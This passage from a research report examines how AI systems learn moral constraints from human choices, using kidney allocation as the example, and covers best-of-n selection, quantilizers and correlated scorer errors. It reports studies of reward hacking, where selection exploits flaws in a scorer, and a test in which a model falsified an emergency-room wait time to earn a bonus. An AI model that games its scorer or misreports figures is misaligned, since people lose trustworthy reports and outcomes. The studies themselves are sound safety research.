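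The answers are about 450 billion times more probable if the doctor has a prohibition. If only 5 years are at stake in each question, both explanations give a probability of 0.38. Asking 2,000 such questions wouldn't distinguish them, because each possible answer is as probable under one explanation as under the other.

A researcher can therefore learn more from a few well-chosen questions than from many easy ones. Each time the doctor keeps the promise with 48 years at stake, the odds in favour of a prohibition rise by a factor of 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75, so three kept promises raise them by a factor of 107. A researcher who doesn't know the doctor's weights can increase the gain in steps and see whether broken promises become more common.

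| Extra years for B | Prohibition | Threshold of 40 years | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 5% | 5% | 19% |
| 35 | 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 50 | 5% | 95% | 83% |

The table gives the chance of a broken promise under each explanation, assuming a 5 percent chance of a slip in either direction for the two rules. A prohibition and a threshold give the same chances until the gain passes 40 years. No finite set of questions can prove that a prohibition is absolute, since the threshold could always be higher than the largest gain tested. For the same reason, the test doesn't exclude a trade-off with a much larger penalty and occasional careless answers.

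A doctor with omission bias would also pass this test, so the researcher should reverse the default as well. If a computer system will reassign the kidney to B unless the doctor stops it, only a doctor who cares about the promise will step in.

The single broken promise may have been a deliberate exception, perhaps because A had offered to give up the kidney in that case. If the researcher repeats the question, a doctor who slipped will probably keep the promise this time, and one who made an exception will probably break it again.

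### Models that process each feature first

People often use thresholds when they explain their kidney decisions. Some people Keswani and colleagues interviewed cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others used *tallying*, which means counting the features that favour each patient but ignoring the size of each advantage.

Cousins and colleagues designed a model that can represent such habits by working in two steps. It first applies an *editing rule* to each feature, which might leave the number unchanged, ignore it, or reduce it to "some" or "none". It then compares the edited features, for example with the Bradley-Terry formula. In that version, the chance of choosing A depends on the difference between the patients' totals:

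h<sub>1</sub>(waiting time) + h<sub>2</sub>(dependents) + h<sub>3</sub>(years gained) + …

If every h is a straight line, this is an ordinary weighted sum. The model learns the shape of each h from a person's answers, so it can represent someone for whom the first dependent matters a great deal and a second adds hardly anything. How the model edits one feature can also depend on another.

The researchers derived this form from conditions weaker than the classical axioms. For instance, the order of the two patients must not matter, and the choice probabilities for A against B and for B against C must determine the probability for A against C. The researchers don't assume that the effect of a feature is proportional to its size.

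They then fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from Boerstler and colleagues' studies, training it on 70 percent of the person's answers and testing it on the rest. They also created five simulated participants who followed rules that people had described in interviews. *Logistic regression* is the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum.

| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated participants |
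|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-step model clearly outperformed a weighted sum on the simulated participants, who were known to use thresholds. With real people it was at most one point more accurate, a small gain given that accuracy typically differed by 5 or 6 points between participants. Either real people used fewer such rules, or the questions seldom distinguished a rule from a weighted sum. Accuracy on ordinary questions can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that 5-year gains couldn't settle the doctor's case.

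The two-step model is useful more for its curves than for its accuracy. One participant's curves showed that years of life gained mattered only if a patient had no dependents, which resembles a priority order. Logistic regression missed this pattern but was nearly as accurate (76 against 78 percent). For a simulated participant who gave a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, the learned curve correctly rose near six years. Nobody has checked whether real participants agree that their curves describe how they decide, and Cousins and colleagues call for studies with users.

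The model still gives each patient a single finite total. It can therefore represent a threshold as a steep step, but it has to treat an absolute prohibition as a very large step and a refusal to rank as a tie.

### Priorities about the whole pattern of decisions

Some principles apply only to groups of cases. For example, a person may want two regions to receive fair shares of the available kidneys, so whether the next kidney should go north or south depends on where the others go. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call a priority *inseparable* if the option it favours in one case can depend on what happens in other cases. They prove that the Bradley-Terry model and related models assume that people have no inseparable priorities and are never undecided.

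Their main example has two goods and two recipients. Suppose the goods are kidneys, and each can go to a patient in the north or the south. The table scores each possible result for someone who wants the worse-off region to get as much as possible, and for someone who wants 60 percent of kidneys to go to the north and 40 percent to the south. The 60:40 score is minus the sum of the squared distances from the two targets, so a perfect score is zero.

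| Where the kidneys go | Score for equality | Score for a 60:40 split |
|---|---|---|
| Both north | 0 | −0.32 |
| One to each region | 1 | −0.02 |
| Both south | 0 | −0.72 |

A survey now asks the person who values equality where the first kidney should go, without mentioning the second. Sending the first north is 1 point better than sending it south if the second goes south, and 1 point worse if the second goes north. Flanigan and Si assume that people treat all the possible rules for the other cases alike, so the two differences cancel and equality has no effect on the answer.

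When a priority cancels exactly in every question, provably no number of comparisons can reveal it, even to a researcher who suspects it is there. Someone who holds the priority gives the same answers as someone who doesn't, apart from a difference in how noisy the answers are.

This can severely affect a trained model. Suppose the person gives equality a weight of 0.9 and favouring relatives, who all live in the north, a weight of 0.1. If only the preference for relatives affects the person's answers, the model learns to send both kidneys north. That allocation scores 0.10 by the person's own weights, while sending one kidney to each region scores 0.95.

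The 60:40 priority doesn't cancel out, but a model fitted to the answers would misrepresent it. If the second kidney goes south, sending the first north improves the score by 0.70. If the second goes north, sending the first south improves it by only 0.30. The person therefore favours the north for the first kidney, and likewise for the second. A Bradley-Terry model fits these answers perfectly by scoring the north higher. A system that maximises the model's scores then sends every kidney north, although the person wanted the south to have 40 percent.

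Other inseparable priorities produce answers that no set of scores can fit, such as circular preferences, and a researcher may mistake these for inconsistency. Memory could have a similar effect, though the proofs do not cover it. A participant who remembers sending one kidney north may send the next one south for balance. The dataset then contains opposite answers to identical questions, as it would if the participant had been guessing.

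These results depend on people giving every possible background equal weight. Someone who knows that the north has received most kidneys so far would probably take that into account, and the answers would then contain some information about fairness. The exact cancellation also comes from very small examples. But Flanigan and Si show that equality is inseparable in a broad class of allocation problems with three or more recipients. They show that other priorities are inseparable too, such as equal treatment, which requires the same decision in two cases that differ only in, say, a patient's ethnicity. A researcher could detect these priorities by asking people to compare whole sets of allocations.

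### Do people mean "never"?

People often state their constraints outright. Psychologists use the term *protected values* for things people say they would not trade for any amount of something else. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives the example of people who think no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest.

Baron and Leshner tested how firmly people hold protected values. When they asked people to think of counterexamples to their own rules, some of these values weakened. People also resolved conflicts between two protected values in much the same way as conflicts between other values.

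*Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* concludes that some protected values are exaggerated statements of moral rules, made by people who haven't imagined a case in which ignoring the rule would be acceptable. If so, many apparent prohibitions are rules that people would set aside if enough were at stake. A designer who gave every stated prohibition infinite weight would then build a system stricter than the people who stated them.

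Not every concession is proof of a trade-off. Someone who would cut down a forest to stop an epidemic may still refuse to do it for any sum of money. Some people may concede an exception because the researcher seems to want one, much as participants in the lottery experiments changed their choices to fit rules designed to be unappealing.

The test with 20 questions is also harder to interpret when protected values conflict. A doctor who would never break a promise or let a child die has to do one of them if a child will die without the kidney promised to A. If the doctor breaks the promise, that is neither a slip nor evidence that the doctor would trade promises for ordinary benefits. Researchers can avoid misreading such cases by asking people for their own counterexamples first and analysing those questions separately.

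### Inferring constraints from behaviour

Engineers have a related problem when they train machines on demonstrations by experts, who often follow unwritten rules. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for inferring such constraints from the experts' behavior.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out a standard version of the idea. The researcher already knows the reward the expert is pursuing. In the simplest case, the probability that the expert takes some course of action is proportional to

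e^(reward) × (1 if the constraint allows it, 0 if it does not)

If an expert keeps passing up large rewards, a constraint is the best explanation. Suppose a doctor's reward is 0.1 for each year of life gained, and giving B a kidney promised to someone else would gain 48 years. Without a constraint, the doctor would give it to B 99 percent of the time, so even one kept promise is strong evidence of a constraint. With 5 years at stake, the doctor would keep the promise 38 percent of the time even without a constraint, so one kept promise is very weak evidence.

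Taken literally, this formula gives any broken promise a probability of zero under the constraint, so it implies that the doctor who kept 19 promises out of 20 has no such constraint. In practice, the method replaces the 1 or 0 with a neural network's output, which can be anywhere between the two, and adjusts the network to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. An occasional slip can then weaken the inferred constraint without ruling it out.

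The method also depends on the expert being close to optimal in pursuing the reward. If a doctor never reassigns kidneys because the hospital's software makes it tedious, the method will wrongly infer a moral rule. Having to know the reward is an even greater obstacle in ethics. A doctor who has no rule about promises but values A's welfare more would make the same choices as one who follows such a rule, so choices alone can't separate the two explanations. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a set of feasible constraints and study how the expert's behaviour and the environment affect the result. Their algorithms choose which situations to explore so that they need less data, but this does not supply the missing reward.

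### Absolute rules and small risks

A person who sincerely holds an absolute rule still has to decide what it requires when outcomes are uncertain. Surgery on a living kidney donor, for example, has some chance of killing the donor. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive to get coffee, because any drive could end in a fatal accident.

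Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that theories with absolute priorities have no good way to handle risk. If a rule against killing forbids any risk of death, it forbids living organ donation and almost everything else. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it hardly ever applies. A limit between these extremes leads to paradox. Suppose the rule allows any risk below 1 percent. It then permits each of two operations that carry a risk of 0.6 percent, but forbids the two together because their combined risk is about 1.2 percent.

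Defenders of absolute rules have tried to find a better limit. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with such priorities can give satisfactory guidance, and Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, argues that the central ideas of simple decision theory should not put off philosophers who believe in duties. But the limit is hard to express as a score. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that if some benefit can outweigh a small risk, a larger benefit can seemingly outweigh a larger risk, in which case the rule is no longer absolute.

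One common proposal treats very small probabilities as zero. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, objects that this would make a tiny risk of killing one person no worse than the same risk of killing a billion. Barrington instead rounds the expected violation, the probability multiplied by the severity. Suppose one killing has a severity of 1 and the rule rounds to the nearest 0.05. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person has an expected violation of 0.001, which rounds to zero, so the choice can be based on ordinary benefits. The same chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected violation of 1, so the rule forbids it.

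Rounding alone would let someone divide a large risk into many small ones, each of which rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once a person has taken some risk. This deals with Huemer's two operations, but it makes the right choice depend on the risks the person has taken before. Someone following the rule could accept a risk on Monday and refuse the same risk on Thursday without changing their mind. The two choices would look contradictory in a dataset that listed them without the person's history of risks.

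Barrington's rule also violates independence, as one of his examples shows. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger. Under the rule, the 1 percent risk of killing Amber rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull the trigger because doing so might save the others. But if he knew that the first chamber was loaded, the rule would forbid pulling the trigger, and if he knew that it was empty, he would have no reason to frighten her. The rule therefore requires him to pull the trigger when he doesn't know whether the first chamber is loaded, even though he should refrain if he knew either way.

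Many decision theorists consider such a pattern irrational, because people who violate independence can end up with outcomes they themselves consider worse. Barrington replies that an absolutist doesn't judge acts by their outcomes alone, so accepting a worse outcome to avoid breaking a duty doesn't violate the absolutist's own standards. That is a reasonable defence of the person, but a model that assumes expected utility would still treat some of their answers as mistakes.

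For example, a doctor may approve an operation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the donor because the recipient would gain 10 years. If the doctor maximizes expected utility, this choice implies that the donor's death is less bad than the loss of 10 / 0.001 = 10,000 years of life. The same doctor may refuse to kill one patient so that 1,000 others can each gain 20 years, a total of 20,000. An expected-utility model trained only on questions about risky operations would wrongly predict that the doctor would agree to the killing. Questions about certain death would reveal the refusal, and repeating both kinds of question would show whether the doctor answers consistently.

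## What goes wrong when learned models propose decisions and score them?

A system that picks the highest-scoring of many proposals can select one that was scored too high by mistake instead of a good one. A violation that is rare in a single proposal is likely to appear among a hundred, and one scoring error can be enough for the system to choose it. Grading a model against human answers can also mislead designers, because a model that copies people's biases can score higher than one that follows their principles.

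### A hundred plans for one kidney

Suppose a hospital has promised its only kidney to Patient A and asks an AI system for a plan. Each plan names the recipient, the date of surgery and the care the other patient will get in the meantime. A *proposer*, trained to imitate plans that doctors wrote, drafts 100 plans. A *scorer*, a reward model trained on people's judgments of plans, rates each one, and the hospital adopts the plan with the highest score. Engineers call this *best-of-n sampling*, where n is the number of proposals. It is popular because it improves results without training the proposer further.

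Doctors occasionally break promises, so a model that imitates them does too. If 2 percent of plans break the promise, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

Suppose the scorer overlooks one violation in ten and gives a hopelessly low score to the rest. Each plan then has a 0.2 percent chance of containing a violation that the scorer overlooks. The chance of at least one among 100 plans is

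1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ = 0.18

Moving from one plan to 100 therefore raises the chance of an undetected violation from 0.2 to 18 percent. A plan with an undetected violation wins only if breaking the promise raises its score. If A would benefit most from the kidney anyway, breaking the promise gives a plan no advantage. But if B would gain many more years of life, a plan that breaks the promise unnoticed scores higher than the plans that keep it, so the rule is least reliable in the cases it exists for.

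The 18 percent figure assumes that the scorer's misses are independent from plan to plan. If the scorer instead misses every violation in one case out of ten and none in the other nine, the average chance falls to 8.7 percent, but the chance in the affected cases is 87 percent.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when no plan breaks a rule. Every score contains some error, and an error in a plan's favour makes that plan more likely to be chosen. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this problem for decisions in general. If three options are all worth zero, and their estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. Someone who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with 10 options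 and 2.51 with 100.

Overrating doesn't always make the choice worse. Suppose the plans' true quality and the scorer's errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best-scoring of 100 plans then has an average score of 3.55 and an average true quality of 1.77. Its score is, on average, twice its true quality, but it is still a good plan, and drawing more proposals would keep improving the choice.

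True quality falls when the highest scores come mainly from errors. The table shows this for a simple case. The true worth of ordinary plans has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer rates these plans exactly. Another 0.2 percent of plans contain an overlooked violation. These plans always get the top score but have a true worth of −5.

| Number of plans | Chance of an overlooked violation | Average true worth of the adopted plan |
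|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2% | 1.4 |
| 30 | 6% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 18% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 86% | −3.9 |

The winning score keeps rising all the way down the table, so a hospital that monitored only scores would see steady improvement.

### Measured declines

Researchers can measure this decline directly by using questions with known answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model from 2024 write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. They also tested a remedy, which trains a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The system lowers an answer's score when these predictions are poor, because the answer is then probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably. The last column of the table gives the results when the system ignored the reward model's scores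 and picked the most typical answer.

| Test | Reward model, at the best n | Reward model, at n = 512 | With the penalty, at n = 512 | Typicality alone, at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The second network trained only on school mathematics, but it also helped on the other two tests. On those two, the reward model did more harm than good at n = 512, because picking the most typical answer worked better than any use of its scores. Performance may decline later or less steeply with larger models and better scorers. Typicality is also a safer guide in mathematics than in ethics, where an unusual plan may reflect a minority view or be morally better than what people normally do.

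In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used an established reward model as the measure of true quality and trained much smaller scorers on its preferences. In some runs, they added noise to 25 percent of the labels to simulate disagreement among people. In some of these runs, selecting more strongly for high scores raised true quality at first and then lowered it. When a scorer's ratings conflict with true quality from the start, it is best not to select at all.

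They recommend hedging, either by using fewer proposals or by choosing each proposal with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one almost always picks the proposal with the top score. Finding the right λ requires a sample of true scores. A hospital has no true scores for kidney plans, and the nearest substitute would be a panel's considered judgments, which would also contain errors.

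### Mistakes that both models share

Suppose the doctors in the data often forgot promises to older patients, and nobody who judged their plans objected. The proposer learns to break those promises, and the scorer learns that breaking them is acceptable. If all the violations in the 2 percent are of this type, the scorer misses every one, and the chance of at least one undetected violation among 100 plans is 87 percent instead of 18 percent. The scorer could still catch nine in ten violations on a test that covered many other kinds of violation.

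A second scorer helps only if it misses different violations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers both accept something false:

p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)) × √(p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

Here p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If two scorers each overlook 10 percent of violations, the results for 100 plans are:

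| Correlation between errors | Violations that both overlook | Chance of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 2% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 8% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 18% |

The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 open models judging factual claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The average was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, so getting the second scorer from another developer would help a little. The measured rates of joint error make even that benefit doubtful. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family, and the order reversed with another type of classifier. Gorbett and colleagues add that errors may be more strongly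 correlated when one model judges text written by another.

More accurate models may still share each other's errors when one proposes decisions and another scores them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of AI judge, though disagreement among the human raters could explain part of that overlap.

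Most of these tasks have an accepted answer, but models also converge on questions of value. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models from different developers chose between actions in everyday scenarios, and the correlations between their value preferences were close to 1.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for shared errors that needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for ethics. Each scorer separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "Plan 1 is fairer than Plan 2" and "Plan 2 is fairer than Plan 1". A scorer that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, whichever plan is fairer, so two scorers that both accept both claims share an error. Among the models' written answers, the check found 30 to 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. It cannot detect a shared prejudice, because two scorers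 that both undervalue older patients will consistently accept one claim and reject the other.

### A penalty, a filter or a draw from the top tenth

The simplest way to build a rule into the system is to subtract a *penalty* from the score of any plan that breaks it. But a search through many plans is good at finding rule-breaking plans whose benefits outweigh the penalty.

Random errors in the training labels make this worse by shrinking the penalty. Suppose everyone who judges the plans thinks the promise must be kept, but 10 percent of their answers are slips. For pairs of otherwise equal plans, a Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2 points between keeping the promise and breaking it. If each extra year of life is worth 0.1 points, gaining 22 more years offsets the penalty for breaking the promise, although nobody in the data believes that it should. If 20 percent of the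 answers are slips, 14 years are enough. The form of the score can also lead to bad choices. Kitch and Shah prove that a weighted sum can do about as badly as guessing, and their proof extends to scores that add up a flexible curve for each feature.

A *filter* is a separate model that judges only whether a plan breaks the rule. It discards the plans that do, and the scorer ranks the rest, so no benefit can make up for a detected violation. Random label errors also do less damage to a filter. If 10 percent of labels are wrong in each direction, a filter with enough data assigns a 90 percent probability of violation to clear violations and 10 percent to clearly acceptable plans, so a 50 percent cutoff still separates the two.

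But a filter that misses one violation in ten leaves the 18 percent risk unchanged. A stricter cutoff catches more violations but also discards more good plans. With 100 plans to choose from, losing a few is usually acceptable, unless they include the only one that would help both patients. The hospital also needs a fallback, such as asking a doctor, when no plan passes. If the labels are biased, the filter learns to admit a whole class of violations, and the scorer will tend to choose from that class because the other plans still have to obey the rule.

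A *quantilizer* limits how strongly the system selects for high scores. It picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of human-like choices. For example, it could draw 100 plans and choose at random among the ten with the highest scores. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the idea, which comes from the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor.

A system that draws at random from the top-scoring tenth of plans cannot choose any plan more than ten times as often as the proposer would. If 0.2 percent of plans contain a violation the scorer overlooks, the chance of adopting one is at most 2 percent, even if all of them reach the top tenth. If the scorer overlooks every violation, the limit is 20 percent, whereas a system that always adopted the top-scoring plan could adopt one with a violation up to 87 percent of the time. Taylor proved the same limit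 for harm in general. The expected harm of drawing from the top tenth is at most 10 times that of imitation, and for the top hundredth at most 100 times.

Taking the best of 10 plans also multiplies the frequency of any plan by at most ten, but it gives a lower average score. If scores follow a normal distribution, a random plan from the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of 10. Taylor showed that no method with the same limit on expected harm can achieve a higher average score than a quantilizer.

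The guarantee depends on the quality of the human choices it starts from. If doctors break promises 30 percent of the time, a limit of ten times that rate rules out nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted set of choices would come from, and warns that drawing from a smaller top share of them can keep improving results until the system suddenly fails. Risk also builds up over repeated decisions. If a hospital accepts a 2 percent risk of an undetected violation in each decision, it will more likely than not have adopted at least one after 35 decisions. If harm requires three particular choices in a row, drawing each from the top tenth could make that sequence 1,000 times as common as it is among people.

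Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee holds when there is a limit on how far the scorer can underrate a plan, but no limit on how far it can overrate one. If only overrating is limited, either imitation or picking the top score gives a better guarantee. In three simulated games with flawed scores, quantilizers always beat systems that maximised the score. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse than it in the other two, one of which was the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey also considered a common way to combine the score with similarity to human behaviour, which is to pick the single action with the best weighted sum of the two. Systems that do this can have arbitrarily large losses when the score is wrong.

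| Design | Rule learned from labels that are wrong at random | Rule learned from labels that lean the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The penalty shrinks, so smaller benefits outweigh the rule. | Violations that people excuse carry little or no penalty. |
| Filter | With enough data, a suitable cutoff still separates clear cases. | A whole class of violations passes, and selection favours it. |
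| Quantilizer | The ranking improves less on imitation, but the limit still holds. | The limit still holds, but people may break the rule so often that it protects nobody. |

### Grading a model against human answers

Designers also treat human answers as correct and report how often a model matches them. Suppose a doctor has a clear principle for choosing between patients but goes against it in 15 percent of pairs. A model that follows the principle exactly will match 85 percent of the doctor's answers. The score of a model that imitates the doctor would depend on what causes the lapses.

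| Model | Doctor lapses at random | Doctor's lapses follow a predictable bias |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the principle exactly | 85% | 85% |
| Copies the doctor, lapses included | 74.5% | 100% |

If the doctor's lapses are random, a copy of the doctor lapses on different questions, so the two match with a probability of 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The principled model gets the best possible score, 0.85. If the doctor instead passes over every patient with a criminal record, a model that learns to do the same gets a perfect score, 15 points above the principled model on a leaderboard. The principled model would seem to have room for improvement, and training it further on the doctor's answers would teach it the prejudice.

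For random lapses, researchers can estimate the highest score that a model could achieve without copying errors. If each judge gives the right answer with probability r, and the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other K − 1 options, two judges agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel planning, applies this formula to judgments with three possible answers. People agreed with one another 71.7 percent of the time, which implies that each was right about 84 percent of the time, so even a perfect model would match them only that often. The tested model matched people 60 percent of the time and was right an estimated 69 percent of the time.

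People depart from their usual answers to hard kidney-allocation questions 10 to 20 percent of the time, so a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 80 to 90 percent of the time. But a retest doesn't reveal a stable bias, so the formula would put the accuracy ceiling at 100 percent for the doctor who passes over patients with criminal records.

A score above a well-estimated ceiling should cause concern. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1 percent of its labels are correct, and notes that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' errors. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats any result above its ceiling as a warning sign. The ceiling may be wrong, the test labels may have leaked into training, or the comparison may be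 unfair, but under this rule the result can't be taken to show that the model is better than people.

Moral questions also have no single answer key when people hold different values. If people split 60 to 40 on a dilemma, no fixed answer can match more than 60 percent of them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo and Röttger, 2025) therefore paired 1,618 real dilemmas with the spread of people's judgments instead of a majority answer. Models reproduced human judgments only where people largely agreed, and drew on a narrower set of values than people did. A high average score on a test made mostly of easy cases would hide these weaknesses.

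Using another model's answers as the answer key adds the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself because it marked their answers correct whenever they made the same mistakes it did. It also marked down more accurate models when they were right and it was wrong.

### Judging by one standard and acting by another

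A model that answers moral questions well may still act badly. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave models the same scenario in two separate conversations, once as the person who must act and once as an observer asked what that person should do. In one scenario, a hospital administrator must report the average emergency-room wait, which is 38 minutes. If the reported figure is below 30, the hospital gets a bonus that pays for three jobs, including the administrator's own. The small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that reporting the honest figure was right, but when it played the administrator, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

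The researcher selected scenarios in which the model's actions were mixed or contradicted its judgment. In 19 percent of them, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong. Because of the selection, this figure doesn't show how often the model misbehaves in general. The model also reasoned before judging but had to act at once, and it still contradicted itself in 10 percent of scenarios of the same type with the temptation removed. The temptation therefore accounts for only part of the gap between its judgments and actions, and the uncertainty range for that part just reaches zero. A more sensitive measure, based on the probability the model assigned to each option, showed a small but clearer effect of temptation.

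The gap between a model's judgments and its actions seems to depend on later training. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 had the gap, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same original model. In the two models with a gap, reasoning about the stakes before acting brought actions closer to judgments. But it also made OLMo-3 more likely to obey a written approval rule when obeying it harmed someone who wasn't present.

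This gap could even help a system that proposes and scores decisions, because a model may catch its own violations if it condemns as a judge what it would do as an actor. But a hospital can't infer how a model will behave as a proposer from its answers on an ethics test. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents.

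A difference between judgment and decision can also reflect a principle. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models, some with and without extended reasoning, cases in which two patients needed one kidney and Patient B had a history of heavy drinking, smoking, drug use or poor diet. On a five-point scale, models rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient. The models usually left it to chance, and their stated reason was that allocating it by behaviour would be unfair. Extended reasoning tended to bring the models' responsibility ratings closer to people's, but not their allocations.

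Someone can consistently hold that B is responsible for drinking and that hospitals shouldn't punish B for it, so this gap is not a contradiction. It can still mislead designers, because a scorer tested only on judgments of responsibility would appear to agree with people almost perfectly. The result also differs from the earlier kidney comparisons by Dickerson and colleagues, in which models seldom chose to flip a coin. Those questions listed the patients' features without asking about blame or fairness, which may explain part of the difference.

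### One preference, two answers

Some systems score options with a language model instead of human judgments. They give the model a description of what a person wants, ask it how much that person would value each option, and fit a utility function to the answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether any single utility function could reproduce such answers in their August 2026 audit, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

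The researchers asked the most the person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for room X and $240 for room Y. If X costs $200 and Y costs $160, X leaves the traveller $100 better off and Y $80. In a direct comparison, the model should estimate that Y would have to be $20 cheaper to be as good as X. If it estimates that Y could cost $15 more and still be as good, its comparison favours Y even though its separate valuations favour X.

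The audit covered six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, and the researchers compared average answers, so random variation between attempts can't explain the results. They divided the questions into nine groups by topic and by the traveller's or tenant's stated wishes. For five models, no utility function fitted the answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, the test ruled out a utility function in four of the nine groups.

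Even the best-fitting utility function typically missed the answers by 2 to 6 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels. Direct comparisons of two offers differed from those implied by separate valuations in 42 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the model, but the preferred offer clearly reversed in only 2 to 12.5 percent (one to six of the 48 comparisons per model). The size of a preference was therefore much less reliable than its direction. This matters most when a system trades one benefit against another, as a kidney scorer does when it weighs years of life against a broken promise.

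The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever they buy, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. It also covered only shopping decisions, with items and wishes that the researchers wrote. People's stated prices shift with the wording of a question too, and Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions. The audit therefore cannot show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

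## Does making a model consistent make its choices ethical?

A model can satisfy every axiom of consistency and still pursue a goal that almost everyone would reject. Training a model to be more consistent can also remove a moral principle along with the mistakes. But inconsistency is also a problem, because a model whose answers depend on the wording of a question is hard to predict and easy to manipulate.

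### Checking a model's answers against each other

In February 2026, Andrews proposed a way to test models without human labels, and revised it in August. The tester gives the model invented choice problems, compares its answers with one another, and applies a penalty if they violate an axiom. A developer could report the penalty as a test result or use it in training to push the model towards consistent answers.

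To test whether a model's probabilities are consistent, the tester chooses events whose logical relations are clear, such as a transplanted kidney lasting five years and the same kidney failing sooner. Suppose the model gives an 80 percent chance that the kidney lasts and a 30 percent chance that it fails sooner. A bettor who used those probabilities should be willing to pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the kidney lasts, and up to 30 cents for one that pays $1 if it fails. At those prices the two tickets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them pays out, so the bettor loses 10 cents whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

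The penalty L is the largest profit that someone betting against the model can guarantee. In each possible outcome, the bettor's profit is

b<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>) + …

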